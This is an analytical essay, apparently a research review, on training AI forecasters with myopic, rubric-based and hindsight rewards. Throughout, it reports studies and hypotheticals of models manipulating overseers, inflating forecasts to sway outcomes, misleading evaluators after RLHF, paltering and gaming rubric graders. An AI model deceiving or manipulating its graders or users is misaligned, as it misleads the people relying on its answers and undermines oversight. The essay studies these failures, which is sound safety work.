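Richard Ngo, whom Farquhar and colleagues cite as a critic, argued more broadly in his 2020 essay *Arguments against myopic training* that predicting the value of an action is much harder than recognising a good result. For example, it is easier to judge a speech after seeing how the audience reacts than from a draft. An overseer who has to judge every action in advance may need to be considerably more capable than the model she is training.

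He also argues that a short horizon makes no difference in principle. Suppose an approval function gives each action $a$ in situation $s$ a value $M(s,a)$. A trainer could instead use ordinary long-horizon training with the reward

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $a'$ is an action available there. This reward subtracts the discounted value of the best next action, so it doesn't count the same future benefit twice. The best behaviour under the two schemes is identical. If planning for the long term helps a model earn one reward, it also helps it earn the other.

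The mathematics is right, as long as the model can't interfere with the training process. But the two schemes match only because the trainer changes the reward along with the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues kept the reward the same, and when it was imperfect, the short horizon prevented tricks that the long one encouraged. A developer with an imperfect reward therefore has a practical reason to care about the horizon.

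The dispute largely disappears for a single forecast. There is no next action, so the subtracted term is zero and $R$ equals $M$. Switching schemes therefore changes nothing, and the forecaster's incentives depend entirely on how the grader determines $M$.

Ngo's third argument is about manipulation. Suppose a model writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda that will sway its overseer. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict how the novel will continue. If she predicts it in enough detail, the propaganda may sway her before the model has written it, but with less detail she may not be able to train the model to write good novels.

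This is a serious problem for long tasks in which each step makes sense only as part of a detailed plan. It is less serious for launch forecasts, because a grader can assess this Monday's probability without imagining the next twelve answers. But the explanation she reads can still sway her, and a short horizon does not prevent that.

Ngo also considered having the overseer wait until the end of an episode and then give approval to each action separately, which he called *semi-myopia*. This makes the overseer's judgments better informed, but he acknowledged that it also leaves more room for manipulation. MONA's rule excludes it because the overseer would see the consequences of the actions before judging them.

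### Goals that come from other training

A model may also have goals that myopic training didn't give it. It first learns from a large body of human writing, and developers may then train it to have a particular character or to complete long tasks. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with such a character might pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning doesn't encourage.

Myopic training might even help create long-term goals. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith argues that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that reach beyond the episode. He counts training on short episodes as training of this kind if it is meant to produce long-term optimisation. MONA's approval fits that description when an overseer rewards advice given in March for its expected effect on a June launch.

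Approval can still discourage actions based on unwanted goals if the overseer can see that the actions are bad. The network that learned to stop blocking the camera shows that training can remove an established habit that lowers the reward, but not that it would remove a goal that seldom affects the reward.

Suppose earlier training has left a forecaster with a preference for products to ship. It might report 40% instead of an honest 33%, because a higher forecast encourages the team. Reporting 40% raises the real chance to 36%. A grader who could measure the gap exactly would deduct only $(0.40-0.36)^2$, or 0.0016, and a real grader would probably not notice the gap.

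## Judging a forecast's reasoning before the outcome is known

On 1 March, a grader can't measure the gap between a forecast of 40% and a real chance of 36%, but she can examine how the model arrived at 40%. *Process-based evaluation* grades the evidence, inferences and revisions behind a forecast, regardless of whether the event happens. The grade is final before the manager reacts, so the model can't raise it by discouraging the team, as long as the grader doesn't try to predict the Brier score.

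### Grading a launch forecast in March

Suppose the model writes this on 1 March:

> The forecast is 70%. The project tracker shows 34 of 40 tasks finished, and the last two launches were on time. The payments feature is three weeks behind, but the lead engineer expects to finish it by mid-May. The forecast is up from 55% last week because the sales team now expects a May launch too.

In answer to a separate question, the model gives a 65% chance of a launch by 1 July. A grader with the company's records could check five things:

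| Check | What she finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | The tracker does show 34 of 40, but "mid-May" is one person's estimate | Partly sound |
| Base rate | The records list ten launches, and five were on time | The model used only the two latest |
| Rival scenarios | The forecast mentions the payments delay but not the security review | Incomplete |
| Coherence | Every launch by 1 June is also a launch by 1 July | 70% and 65% can't both be right |
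| Update | The sales team got its date from the lead engineer | The model counted one estimate twice |

Her findings would be the same whether or not the product ships, but she can't determine from them what the forecast should have been. The records support a starting point of 50%, and the tracker might justify a higher or lower number. Equally careful arguments for 45% and 65% could earn the same grade, whereas a proper scoring rule would on average give a better score to whichever was closer to the true probability. The five checks also don't cover whether the forecast allows for the team's reaction to it.

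Coherence is the easiest property to check automatically, because checking it requires no opinion about the event. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tested the coherence of 21 language models on Prophet Arena, their benchmark of events from the prediction market Kalshi. They checked whether the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to about 100%, and whether a model gave a narrower claim, such as Bitcoin ending the year above $220,000, no more probability than a broader one, such as it ending above $200,000.

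Every model scored at least 99.3% on the first check and at least 90.1% on the second. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score on the first and scored 98.7% on the second. But it also had the worst Brier score of the 23 models on the main benchmark, 0.303, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Coherence checks can catch a mistake like the July forecast, but coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong.

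### DeepForecaster's rubric

Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) used grades of this kind as a training reward in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*. Their system, DeepForecaster, is a 35-billion-parameter language model that searches the web in several rounds. After a round, it can write its probabilities, reasons, evidence and remaining questions in a notebook. The surrounding software, or *harness*, then deletes the raw search results, and the model continues from the notebook.

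A second model, GLM-5.2, grades each round under five headings, whose initials give the rubric its name, SEIPH:

- Search: whether the model looked for facts that could change the forecast, and stopped when the results became repetitive.
- Evidence: whether the sources are reliable, current and about the right event, and whether the model avoided counting repeated reports as separate evidence.
- Inference: whether the model kept facts apart from assumptions and considered rival scenarios.
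- Probability: whether the number has a defensible basis and any change matches the new evidence.
- History: whether the notebook records the evidence, the conflicts and the uncertainty faithfully.

Each heading has three items worth 0, 1 or 2 points, for a maximum of six. The grade $U$ is the average fraction of points earned across the headings. If there is no notebook to assess, GLM-5.2 leaves out History. The reward for the round is

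$$r = \begin{cases} U & \text{if the round contains no fatal error,} \\ -1 & \text{if it contains one.} \end{cases}$$

Fatal errors include inventing a fact, distorting the evidence in the notebook, switching to a different event or date, using a leaked outcome, and giving invalid probabilities.

The sample launch forecast might earn 4 points for Search, 3 for Evidence, 4 for Inference and 1 for Probability, for a total of 12 out of 24 and a reward of 0.5. If the model had written that the payments feature was finished, the reward would be −1 however good the rest was. The incoherent July forecast wouldn't lower the reward, because GLM-5.2 grades one question at a time.

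Under its instructions, GLM-5.2 must judge whether the forecasting model's number fits that model's own evidence, without making its own forecast or guessing the outcome. This keeps it from favouring a discouraging forecast because of the Brier score it expects. A well-supported number can therefore get full marks even if GLM-5.2 would have predicted something quite different.

Chai and colleagues trained on 680 questions before any had resolved, so the answers couldn't leak from the web. With outcome reward, the trainer has to either wait for questions to resolve or use resolved ones, whose answers could leak.

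### When flawed reasoning gets the right answer

Part of the case for the rubric comes from 150 attempts by leading models to forecast 30 live Polymarket questions. Chai and colleagues found errors in some of the reasoning, such as overstated evidence or probability changes without adequate support, and verified them by hand. Attempts with errors predicted the right outcome about as often as attempts without them. They conclude that errors in reasoning can't be detected from outcomes.

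That is too strong for a sample of this size. Even if the two groups were equally large, all 150 attempts were independent and about three-quarters were right, a difference of less than 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The attempts weren't independent, because they shared 30 outcomes. The comparison also counts only whether a forecast was on the right side of 50%, so it doesn't penalise a model for jumping from 60% to 95% without new evidence. The Brier score would, on average.

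The finding could also be evidence against the rubric. If these errors made no difference to accuracy, teaching a model to avoid them wouldn't improve its forecasts. Rubric training makes sense if the errors reduce accuracy over many questions but are rarely detectable from a single outcome. Training a model on the rubric and scoring its forecasts against outcomes would test this.

### How much the rubric improved the forecasts

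Chai and colleagues did this on two sets of questions. One was Polymarket-Sim, which they built from Polymarket events due to resolve the next day. The other was ForecastBench, a public benchmark that mixes prediction-market questions with questions about data series such as temperatures. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Version of the model | Polymarket-Sim, 126 questions | ForecastBench, 229 questions |
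|---|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary harness | 0.221 | 0.198 |
| Untrained, notebook harness | 0.193 | Missed the deadline |
| After supervised training | 0.162 | 0.192 |
| After rubric training with GRPO | 0.160 | 0.176 |
| After rubric training with PPO | 0.147 | 0.151 |
| Market price at the deadline | 0.134 | Not reported |

In supervised training, the model learned to use the notebook by imitating 4,730 recorded rounds. GLM-5.2 had already removed attempts with invented facts or contradictions, so this stage also involved some judgment of reasoning. Rubric training followed, using either GRPO, which compares four attempts at the same question, or PPO, which compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward.

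On Polymarket-Sim, the PPO version improved on the untrained model by 0.074. Of that gain, 0.028 came from the harness, 0.031 from supervised training and 0.015, or about a fifth, from rubric training. On ForecastBench, rubric training accounted for 0.041 of the 0.047 gain, or nearly nine-tenths. With GRPO, rubric training's share was about 3% on Polymarket-Sim and 73% on ForecastBench.

Shares that vary this much are a sign of small tests. Yang and colleagues report a 95% margin of ±0.015 for GPT-5's Brier score on 152 events, which is as large as the whole PPO gain on Polymarket-Sim. Comparing two versions of a model on the same questions is more precise, but Chai and colleagues don't report margins for those differences. The PPO gain on ForecastBench is larger and harder to attribute to chance. After PPO, the model scored better there than much larger models, including GPT-5.5 (0.184)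 and Kimi-K2.6 (0.175).

The same rubric was less dependable when Chai and colleagues trained the model in the ordinary harness, without the notebook and with one grade for each whole attempt. On Polymarket-Sim, PPO worsened the Brier score from 0.221 to 0.238, while GRPO improved it to 0.162. They attribute the better results with the notebook to more frequent feedback. But the models without the notebook had also skipped supervised training, which could explain some or all of the difference.

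Some of the gain may come from reading market prices. The rubric gives credit for anchoring a probability on a base rate, a market price or an explicit breakdown into scenarios, and DeepForecaster can look up prices on Polymarket. In one case, the question was whether a character would say "Leprechaun" in a television episode. The GRPO version started at 4%, then found that a central character was half leprechaun and that the market price for "yes" was high. It ended at 95%, and the word was spoken. Because the market outscored every model on Polymarket-Sim, relying on its price could improve a model's score without improving its reasoning much, and the manager's launch has no market price to rely on.

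Other results are more encouraging for her. On Polymarket-Sim, all 26 forecasts that the PPO version made with more than 90% confidence were right. It also corrected its own mistake about the resolution rule on a question about whether Airbnb's stock would reach $188 in a given week. It first answered 98%, because the stock had already traded at $189.33. It lowered the forecast in steps to 45% after its reasoning took into account that only prices after the market's creation counted. The stock didn't reach $188 in that period. A grader could have spotted the mistake before the outcome was known, just as she could spot a launch forecast that treated a test version as a product that customers can download.

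### What the variance theorem assumes

Outcome reward is noisy even when it is right on average. Suppose that before a round of research, the model's expected Brier reward is −0.25. The research then justifies a forecast of 70%, which raises the expected reward to −0.21, so the round was worth 0.04. If the trainer waits until June and subtracts the earlier expectation from the actual reward, the round gets +0.16 if the product ships and −0.24 if it doesn't. With a 70% chance of shipping, these average 0.04, but no single launch gives that value. The trainer would need about 80 such launches for the average gain to reach the usual 5% significance threshold.

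An ideal rubric would award 0.04 in March. Chai and colleagues prove that this would make training less noisy without changing its average direction. Let $R$ be the final reward, $V_k$ the reward expected before round $k$, and $z_k$ the direction in which training adjusts the model to make that round's actions more likely. The two updates are

$$g_k^{\text{outcome}} = z_k\,(R - V_k), \qquad g_k^{\text{rubric}} = z_k\,(V_{k+1} - V_k).$$

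Their averages are equal, and the variance of the rubric update is lower by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|z_k\|^2\,\mathrm{Var}(R \mid \mathcal{F}_{k+1})\right],$$

where $\mathcal{F}_{k+1}$ is everything that has happened up to the end of the round. The conditional variance is the uncertainty about the final reward that remains at that point. The rubric update removes this noise because it doesn't use the outcome.

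The proof assumes that the rubric's grade equals $V_{k+1} - V_k$, the amount by which the round raised the expected final reward. Chai and colleagues present this as a theoretical target, not as a property of SEIPH. A careful search that finds nothing new can earn full marks from SEIPH without raising the expected reward, so a grade of 0.5 doesn't mean that the round improved the expected Brier score by half a point.

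An imperfect rubric can still be a better training signal than the outcome. Chai and colleagues show that the rubric's update is closer to the correct average than the outcome's update if the error from misgrading is smaller than the difference between the two updates' standard deviations. They don't measure this error for SEIPH, which would require comparing SEIPH grades with eventual Brier scores over many resolved questions.

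A rubric that met the assumption perfectly would also reward discouraging the team, just as a grader who correctly predicted the Brier score would.

### Echo's method of choosing a rubric

One way to tie a rubric more closely to outcomes is to use outcomes to choose its criteria. UniPat AI (2026) describes such a method in a press release for EchoZ-1.0, the forecasting model in its Echo project. EchoZ is rewarded for the quality of its reasoning, so it can train on questions that haven't resolved yet. To choose the rubric, software scores models' reasoning on candidate criteria and looks for the criteria whose scores correlate best with the models' Elo ratings, a chess-style ranking based here on real outcomes.

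For politics, the search ended with 20 criteria. One is whether the forecaster notices that an expected event hasn't happened, and another is whether it distinguishes what officials post on social media from what they do. The launch forecaster might benefit from similar criteria, such as whether it notices that nobody has booked the security review.

The press release offers only weak evidence that the method works. EchoZ leads UniPat AI's own leaderboard with a rating of 1034.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro follows with 1032.2. Under the usual Elo formula, EchoZ would win 50.3% of comparisons between the two. The company publishes the predictions and results so that others can check them. But the release doesn't compare EchoZ with a version trained on other criteria, so the contribution of the rubric search is unknown.

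Outcomes affect EchoZ's training through the choice of a rubric, which limits how much information they can convey. Choosing one rubric from 1,000 candidates conveys at most 10 bits, as much as the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. Rewarding forecasts on 680 yes-or-no questions by their outcomes could convey up to 680 bits. The chosen rubric can pass on general lessons, such as the value of checking what officials do, but not the fact that a particular launch was delayed. The release doesn't specify how many candidates the software compares or how often it repeats the search, and each repetition allows outcomes to convey more information.

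Even a narrow channel could teach a model something harmful. Suppose each model on the leaderboard advised different teams, and the pessimistic models ranked highest because they had discouraged the teams they advised. The search might then select "gives weight to reasons for delay" as a criterion, and training would reward pessimism about every launch. As with other comparisons between models, the risk is much lower if all the models forecast the same events.

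The search may also pick criteria that correlate with the ranking by chance. With only 12 models on the leaderboard, about 5% of useless criteria would have a correlation of at least 0.58, positive or negative, with the ranking. UniPat AI could test for this by checking whether the selected criteria predict the ranking of new models on later questions.

A more cautious developer could write the rubric first and use outcomes only to validate it. The developer would grade forecasts of last year's launches without looking at the results, then check whether the forecasts with high grades also had better Brier scores. The decision to keep or discard the rubric carries only one bit of information about the outcomes. If the launches were already settled when the model answered, the check can't favour a rubric because it rewards influence over outcomes. Repeating the check after every small revision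 would gradually fit the rubric to the quirks of those launches.

### Whether a good grade means a good forecast

Human and model graders seem to agree fairly well about the quality of a forecast's reasoning. In Prophet Arena, Claude Sonnet 4 scored forecasters' explanations from 1 to 5 on how well the forecaster chose sources, extracted evidence, combined it, based the probability on it, and handled uncertainty. Yang and colleagues had people score 170 of the same explanations without knowing which model wrote them or how Claude had scored them. Their scores differed from Claude's by 0.42 points on average, and over 94% were within one point.

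Most of the models' average marks fell between 3 and 4, so a judge that gave everything 3.5 might also have come within a point much of the time. Yang and colleagues report average differences instead of correlations, so their check doesn't show how well Claude separates better explanations from worse ones. Even if people and Claude agree on a mark, it may have nothing to do with accuracy.

Among the 11 models with published marks, those with higher average marks tend to have better Brier scores, with a rank correlation of about 0.89. But a more capable model may both explain itself better and forecast better, without one causing the other. Training requires a harder comparison, between better and worse answers from the same model.

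Yang and colleagues also compared forecasts made with the prompt that elicited these explanations to those made with the ordinary prompt. Brier scores rose or fell by less than 0.02 for every model, and they found no meaningful improvement. They suggest that the longer explanation mainly summarises the forecast. If so, training a model to write better explanations might not change its forecasts much.

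In *WORLDREASONER*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) compared models' reasoning with what later happened. They gave models questions that had already resolved, along with articles dated before a simulated forecast date. For each question, software used later articles to build a record of the events that led to the outcome. They then measured how many of the sources a model cited appeared in that record, and how many of the five most important events the model identified.

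When models searched for articles and drew a diagram of causes and effects, 62.6% of the sources behind correct forecasts appeared in the later record, compared with 48.0% for incorrect forecasts. When they searched without drawing a diagram, the figures were 63.7% and 61.5%. Correct forecasts therefore had noticeably better sources only in some set-ups. Drawing the diagram made the reasoning more explicit but lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.4%.

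The later record is unreliable. Human reviewers accepted 68.3% of the 492 events they checked and rejected 23.0% because the event was invented, had the wrong date or didn't match its source. Hindsight also changes what looks relevant. A forecast that included a justified concern about the security review in March could lose credit because the review went well in April.

WorldReasoner grades reasoning against a reference that depends on what happened after the forecast date, so a training reward based on it would not be evaluation at answer time. If a question were still unresolved when the model answered, the model could earn a higher reward by helping to bring about the events it had listed.

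### A proxy now or a noisy outcome later

Han and colleagues, who built FutureWorld to train on real outcomes, object that process rewards are only a proxy. People want forecasts that turn out to be accurate, but a model trained on Echo's rubrics learns to satisfy the rubrics. DeepForecaster gives an example of the gap. The GRPO version's average confidence on ForecastBench rose from 69.8% to 74.9% between its first and last notebook entries, while its Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.176 to 0.183.

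Chai and colleagues reply that outcomes can take weeks or months to arrive and that training on them may reward a lucky guess. Questions that resolve the next day or have already resolved avoid much of the delay, and training on outcomes has worked despite the noise from luck. Outcomes are least useful for a company that wants to train only on its own launches, because at four launches a year it would need 20 years to collect the 80 outcomes in the earlier example.

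Nobody has yet settled the dispute with a direct test. Chai and colleagues tried different harnesses and training algorithms, but they didn't train a version of DeepForecaster on outcomes. A fair test would train two copies of the same model with the same harness and questions, rewarding one with SEIPH grades and the other with Brier scores.

*Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), by Chang, Atanasov and colleagures including Philip Tetlock, reports a similar comparison on people. The study randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their reasoning, their accuracy or both. Those who answered for accuracy forecast better than those who answered for reasoning, and the gap grew over time, but the reasoning group was better at passing on useful knowledge to others. People who answered for both were more accurate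 than the reasoning group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy group.

The result supports Han and colleagues on accuracy, though people who are accountable to an organiser may not respond as a model does to a training reward. The main reason for avoiding outcome reward also did not apply in the tournament, because its forecasters had little power to change the world events they were predicting.

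## How approval can reward persuasion over accuracy

An *approval reward* equals how good an overseer thinks an answer is. At answer time she can't see what the answer will lead to, so she has to rely on her expectations, which the answer itself helps shape. For example, a grader who marks a launch forecast on 1 March gets much of what she believes about the launch from the forecast. Training can therefore raise approval by improving the answer or by improving her opinion of it. A short training horizon doesn't prevent the second, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge for MONA.

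### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, state this argument formally. A conversation with an adviser leaves the user in a state of mind $z$, which determines what she believes and what she does next. Let $U(s,z)$ be the benefit she can expect if the facts are $s$ and she acts on $z$. The *foresight value* of the conversation is

$$V_{\text{fore}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}\,[U(s,z)],$$

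where $b(z)$ is her own belief about the facts after the conversation. The *hindsight value* is

$$V_{\text{hind}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim m}\,[U(s,z)],$$

where $m$ is the belief of a separate model of the world that hasn't read the conversation. An answer can change either value by changing what she does. It can also raise the foresight value by changing what she believes about the facts, even if her decision gets worse.

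Suppose the model recommends dropping the payments feature. Following this advice is worth +1 to the manager if it works and −1 if it fails, and keeping the current plan is worth 0. The real chance that the advice works is 40%.

| What the model tells her | What she does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a 40% chance of working | Leaves the plan alone | 0 | 0 |
| It has a 90% chance of working | Drops the feature | +0.8 | −0.2 |

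If she believes whatever the model tells her, an approval reward is 0.8 higher for the false answer, even though that answer leaves her 0.2 worse off.

*Hindsight feedback* is approval that the overseer gives after seeing the real or simulated consequences of following the answer. Liang and colleagues prove that it becomes reliable if it looks far enough ahead. If it stops after $N$ steps, its estimate of the difference between two advisers is off by at most

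$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step. A manager who looked only at whether the product shipped by 1 June would miss the engineers who resigned in July.

### Shop assistants trained on satisfaction

Liang and colleagues tested the argument with simulated shopping. A customer has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and usually wants the cheapest item that meets it. The chatbot can see the features of three items, but the customer can't. Their method, *hindsight simulation*, works like this:

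1. The customer questions the chatbot and then buys one of the items or none.
2. A world model reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement.
3. The customer compares the experience with that of using another chatbot.
4. Training makes the preferred chatbot's answers more likely.

Training on immediate feedback leaves out the second step. A 70-billion-parameter language model served as both the customer and the world model, and the chatbots had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each task supplied 10,000 comparisons for training. Liang and colleagues scored a purchase at −1 if it failed the requirement, and otherwise as the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0.

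On a scale from −1 to 1, the 7-billion-parameter chatbot trained on immediate feedback earned an average satisfaction rating of 0.97, while its customers' average utility was −0.71. When it was trained with hindsight simulation instead, the rating was 0.41 and the utility was 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, so the method didn't depend on a much stronger world model.

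Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In both, training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight simulation raised utility. The shopping chatbots also performed differently on a task other than shopping, recognising invented answers. The original 8-billion-parameter model was right 57% of the time, the version trained on immediate feedback 50%, and the hindsight version 58%.

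They then recruited 200 people online to shop with one of two versions of the 8-billion-parameter chatbot. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight simulation |
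|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were nearly equal, so a developer who saw only those would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first rating did not correlate significantly with utility.

The study tested small models in an artificial shop. Participants chose among pre-written questions in ten scenarios, and the study took about five minutes. The "outcome" was a fact that already existed when the chatbot answered. Anyone with the product table could have caught a false claim about 8K resolution immediately, but nobody can look up in March whether the product will ship by June. The study is good evidence that approval can diverge from benefit when the approver lacks information, but it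 doesn't test forecasts.

Feedback given in hindsight also failed to catch information the chatbot left out. In one simulated conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. Because it had adjustable racks, the outcome didn't show that there was a cheaper option. Similarly, a manager who follows a decent plan won't learn from the result that the adviser left out a better one.

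*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined chatbots from the same shopping experiments and concluded that training on approval had made them less likely to report the truth but had not made their beliefs less accurate. It estimated those beliefs from the probabilities the chatbots gave to multiple-choice answers. When a chatbot's information showed that an item lacked the desired feature, the training raised the share of answers claiming that the item had it from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the information didn't mention the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The second increase is more worrying for forecasting, where the fact in question is always unknown at answer time.

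### Convincing people who want the right answer

Unlike the shoppers, who judged a service they had used, the evaluators in an older experiment had only to judge correctly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model to imitate human ratings, then trains the main model to score well on it. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. They earned more for correct verdicts, and those judging answers could read the passage.

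Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs after the models were trained, but the outputs were barely more correct. Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading task. With one, evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% before training, and with the other they accepted 70.2%, up from 46.7%. They also accepted 47.9% of incorrect programs, up from 29.6%. The trained models invented more convincing quotations, and their faulty programs passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

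Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the training code. The code didn't give the reward model the passage, and it gave the model being trained such a short extract that about 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. They repeated the reading experiment with one of the reward models, using the full text, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no sign of the model exploiting its reward. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators.

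This makes the experiment weaker evidence about ordinary training, where the reward model normally sees the material. But careful people with the passage in front of them still accepted more of the wrong answers after training.

A forecast's grader falls between the two set-ups. In March, she has the project tracker and the launch records, which is more than the faulty reward model had, but she can't yet know the outcome. Missing information of this kind would be a bug in a reading task, but it is unavoidable when a question is still open. It doesn't always lead to exploitation, though. When Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the bug that withheld text but kept their newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and the model didn't learn to exploit the reward.

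### How persuasive current models are

Models in 2026 are far more persuasive than those Wen and colleagues tested. In June 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere released *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

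The AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points more than debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. After coaching that included practice against the AI, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

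The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between the study's groups of persuaders, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' impression that the other party had lied or made things up.

The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 to 1.9 points over five to ten months. This makes it somewhat less worrying for politics, but the fading helps little in training because a grader records her mark soon after reading the answer.

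Hackenburg and colleagues instructed these systems to persuade, so the study shows what a model can do but not what approval training would make it do. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), gives more direct evidence about training. It tested 19 language models, some with extra training for persuasion, on 76,977 people. This training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also systematically reduced factual accuracy.

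### False precision and selective evidence

The same pressure can be worked out for a forecast. Suppose a grader thinks a launch has a 50% chance before she reads the forecast $p$, which then moves her a fraction $k$ of the way towards it. Her new belief is $0.5 + k(p-0.5)$. If she grades the forecast by the Brier score she now expects it to get, she expects

$$0.25 + (1-2k)(p-0.5)^2.$$

If the forecast moves her less than halfway toward it, 50% gets the best grade, but if it moves her more than halfway, certainty does. In the table, the real chance is 70% and nobody acts on the forecast. Lower scores are better.

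| Forecast | Score expected by a sceptical grader ($k=0.2$) | Score expected by a trusting grader ($k=0.8$) | True expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 70% | 0.274 | 0.226 | 0.210 |
| 95% | 0.372 | 0.129 | 0.273 |

Neither grader gives her highest mark to 70%. The algebra is the same as for a forecast that influences the launch, except that here the forecast influences only the grader's belief. Anything that makes her trust the number more raises $k$, whether or not it makes the launch easier to predict. For example, a report of "94.6%" may look calculated, and twenty facts about the project may look like thorough research.

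A rubric avoids this problem if it doesn't ask the grader to predict the score, but the model also chooses which evidence she sees. The sample forecast from March mentioned the two latest launches, which were on time, but not the eight before them, five of which were late. Liang and colleagues call this *paltering*, the use of true statements to create a false impression, and found that approval training made it more frequent and more harmful.

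### Approving of the report or of the news

A grader may also like a forecast because she likes what it predicts. Suppose a manager can estimate the real chance $q$ exactly, but her mark also rises with the forecast because she wants the product to ship:

$$-(p-q)^2 + 0.2p.$$

The highest-scoring forecast is then $q + 0.1$. If the real chance is 70%, a forecast of 80% loses 0.01 for inaccuracy and gains 0.02 for optimism. She knows the right number, so the forecast doesn't mislead her. The model has learned to inflate its forecasts because she rewards optimism. A manager who hoped to cancel the product would bias the forecast downward.

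The two kinds of approval are harder to separate when the model gives advice, because the manager has good reason to prefer a plan that ships on time. If the model recommends dropping the payments feature and puts the chance of then shipping on time at 85%, she should mark the plan on how much it helps and the 85% on whether it is right. If she gave the whole answer a single mark, an inflated probability could make the plan look better. She could give two marks, but her enthusiasm for the plan may still affect her view of the number. It would be safer if somebody with no interest in the launch marked the probability.

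### Who gives the approval

The effect of approval training depends on who approves.

| Approver | Reason to trust her or it | What can win approval for a bad forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The manager who will use the forecast | She loses if it is wrong | Good news, and claims she can't check |
| An operator who wants the plan passed | He knows the project | A number that will convince the board |
| A disinterested expert | She gains nothing from either answer | Missing evidence, and too little time |
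| A language model with a rubric | It can check every answer in the same way | Text that appears to satisfy each item |

The operator's case differs from the others because the model can win his approval for a wrong forecast without fooling him. Suppose the operator is a project's sponsor, and he grades the forecasts that go to the company's board. He may know that 40% is right and still approve of 80%, because the board will fund the project if it sees the higher figure. Knowing more about the project doesn't make him a better grader, and it may help him choose figures that the board can't easily refute. Training on his approval would then teach the model to persuade the board, even though the board doesn't grade the forecasts.

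Users want accurate answers, but they often know the least about the subject. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in deployed systems. They doubt that the experiment by Wen and colleagues shows that feedback from paid annotators, who work under different conditions, has the same effect.

Experts can sometimes find flaws in polished writing that would impress other people. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took the written exam for membership of Poland's National Board of Appeal, in which candidates must write a legal judgment. The examining committee praised the models' style and language, but none of the models produced a consistent, logically sound judgment based on the right provisions. The study warns that such texts could mislead non-experts into thinking they are legally correct.

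A model that grades with a rubric has different weaknesses. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions while another model graded its answers against a checklist. They used three stronger models to check the grades. With a weak grader, the share of newly awarded medical points that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The grader often gave credit when an answer met only half of a requirement or implied something without stating it. With a strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

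Even the strong grader didn't ensure better answers. Judges using the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues link the checklist gains to longer answers with more claims, a feature also associated with persuasiveness in the political conversations.

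### Protecting the grader

Choosing graders with no stake in the launch avoids the preference for good news, but the answer can still shape their beliefs, as it did with the evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

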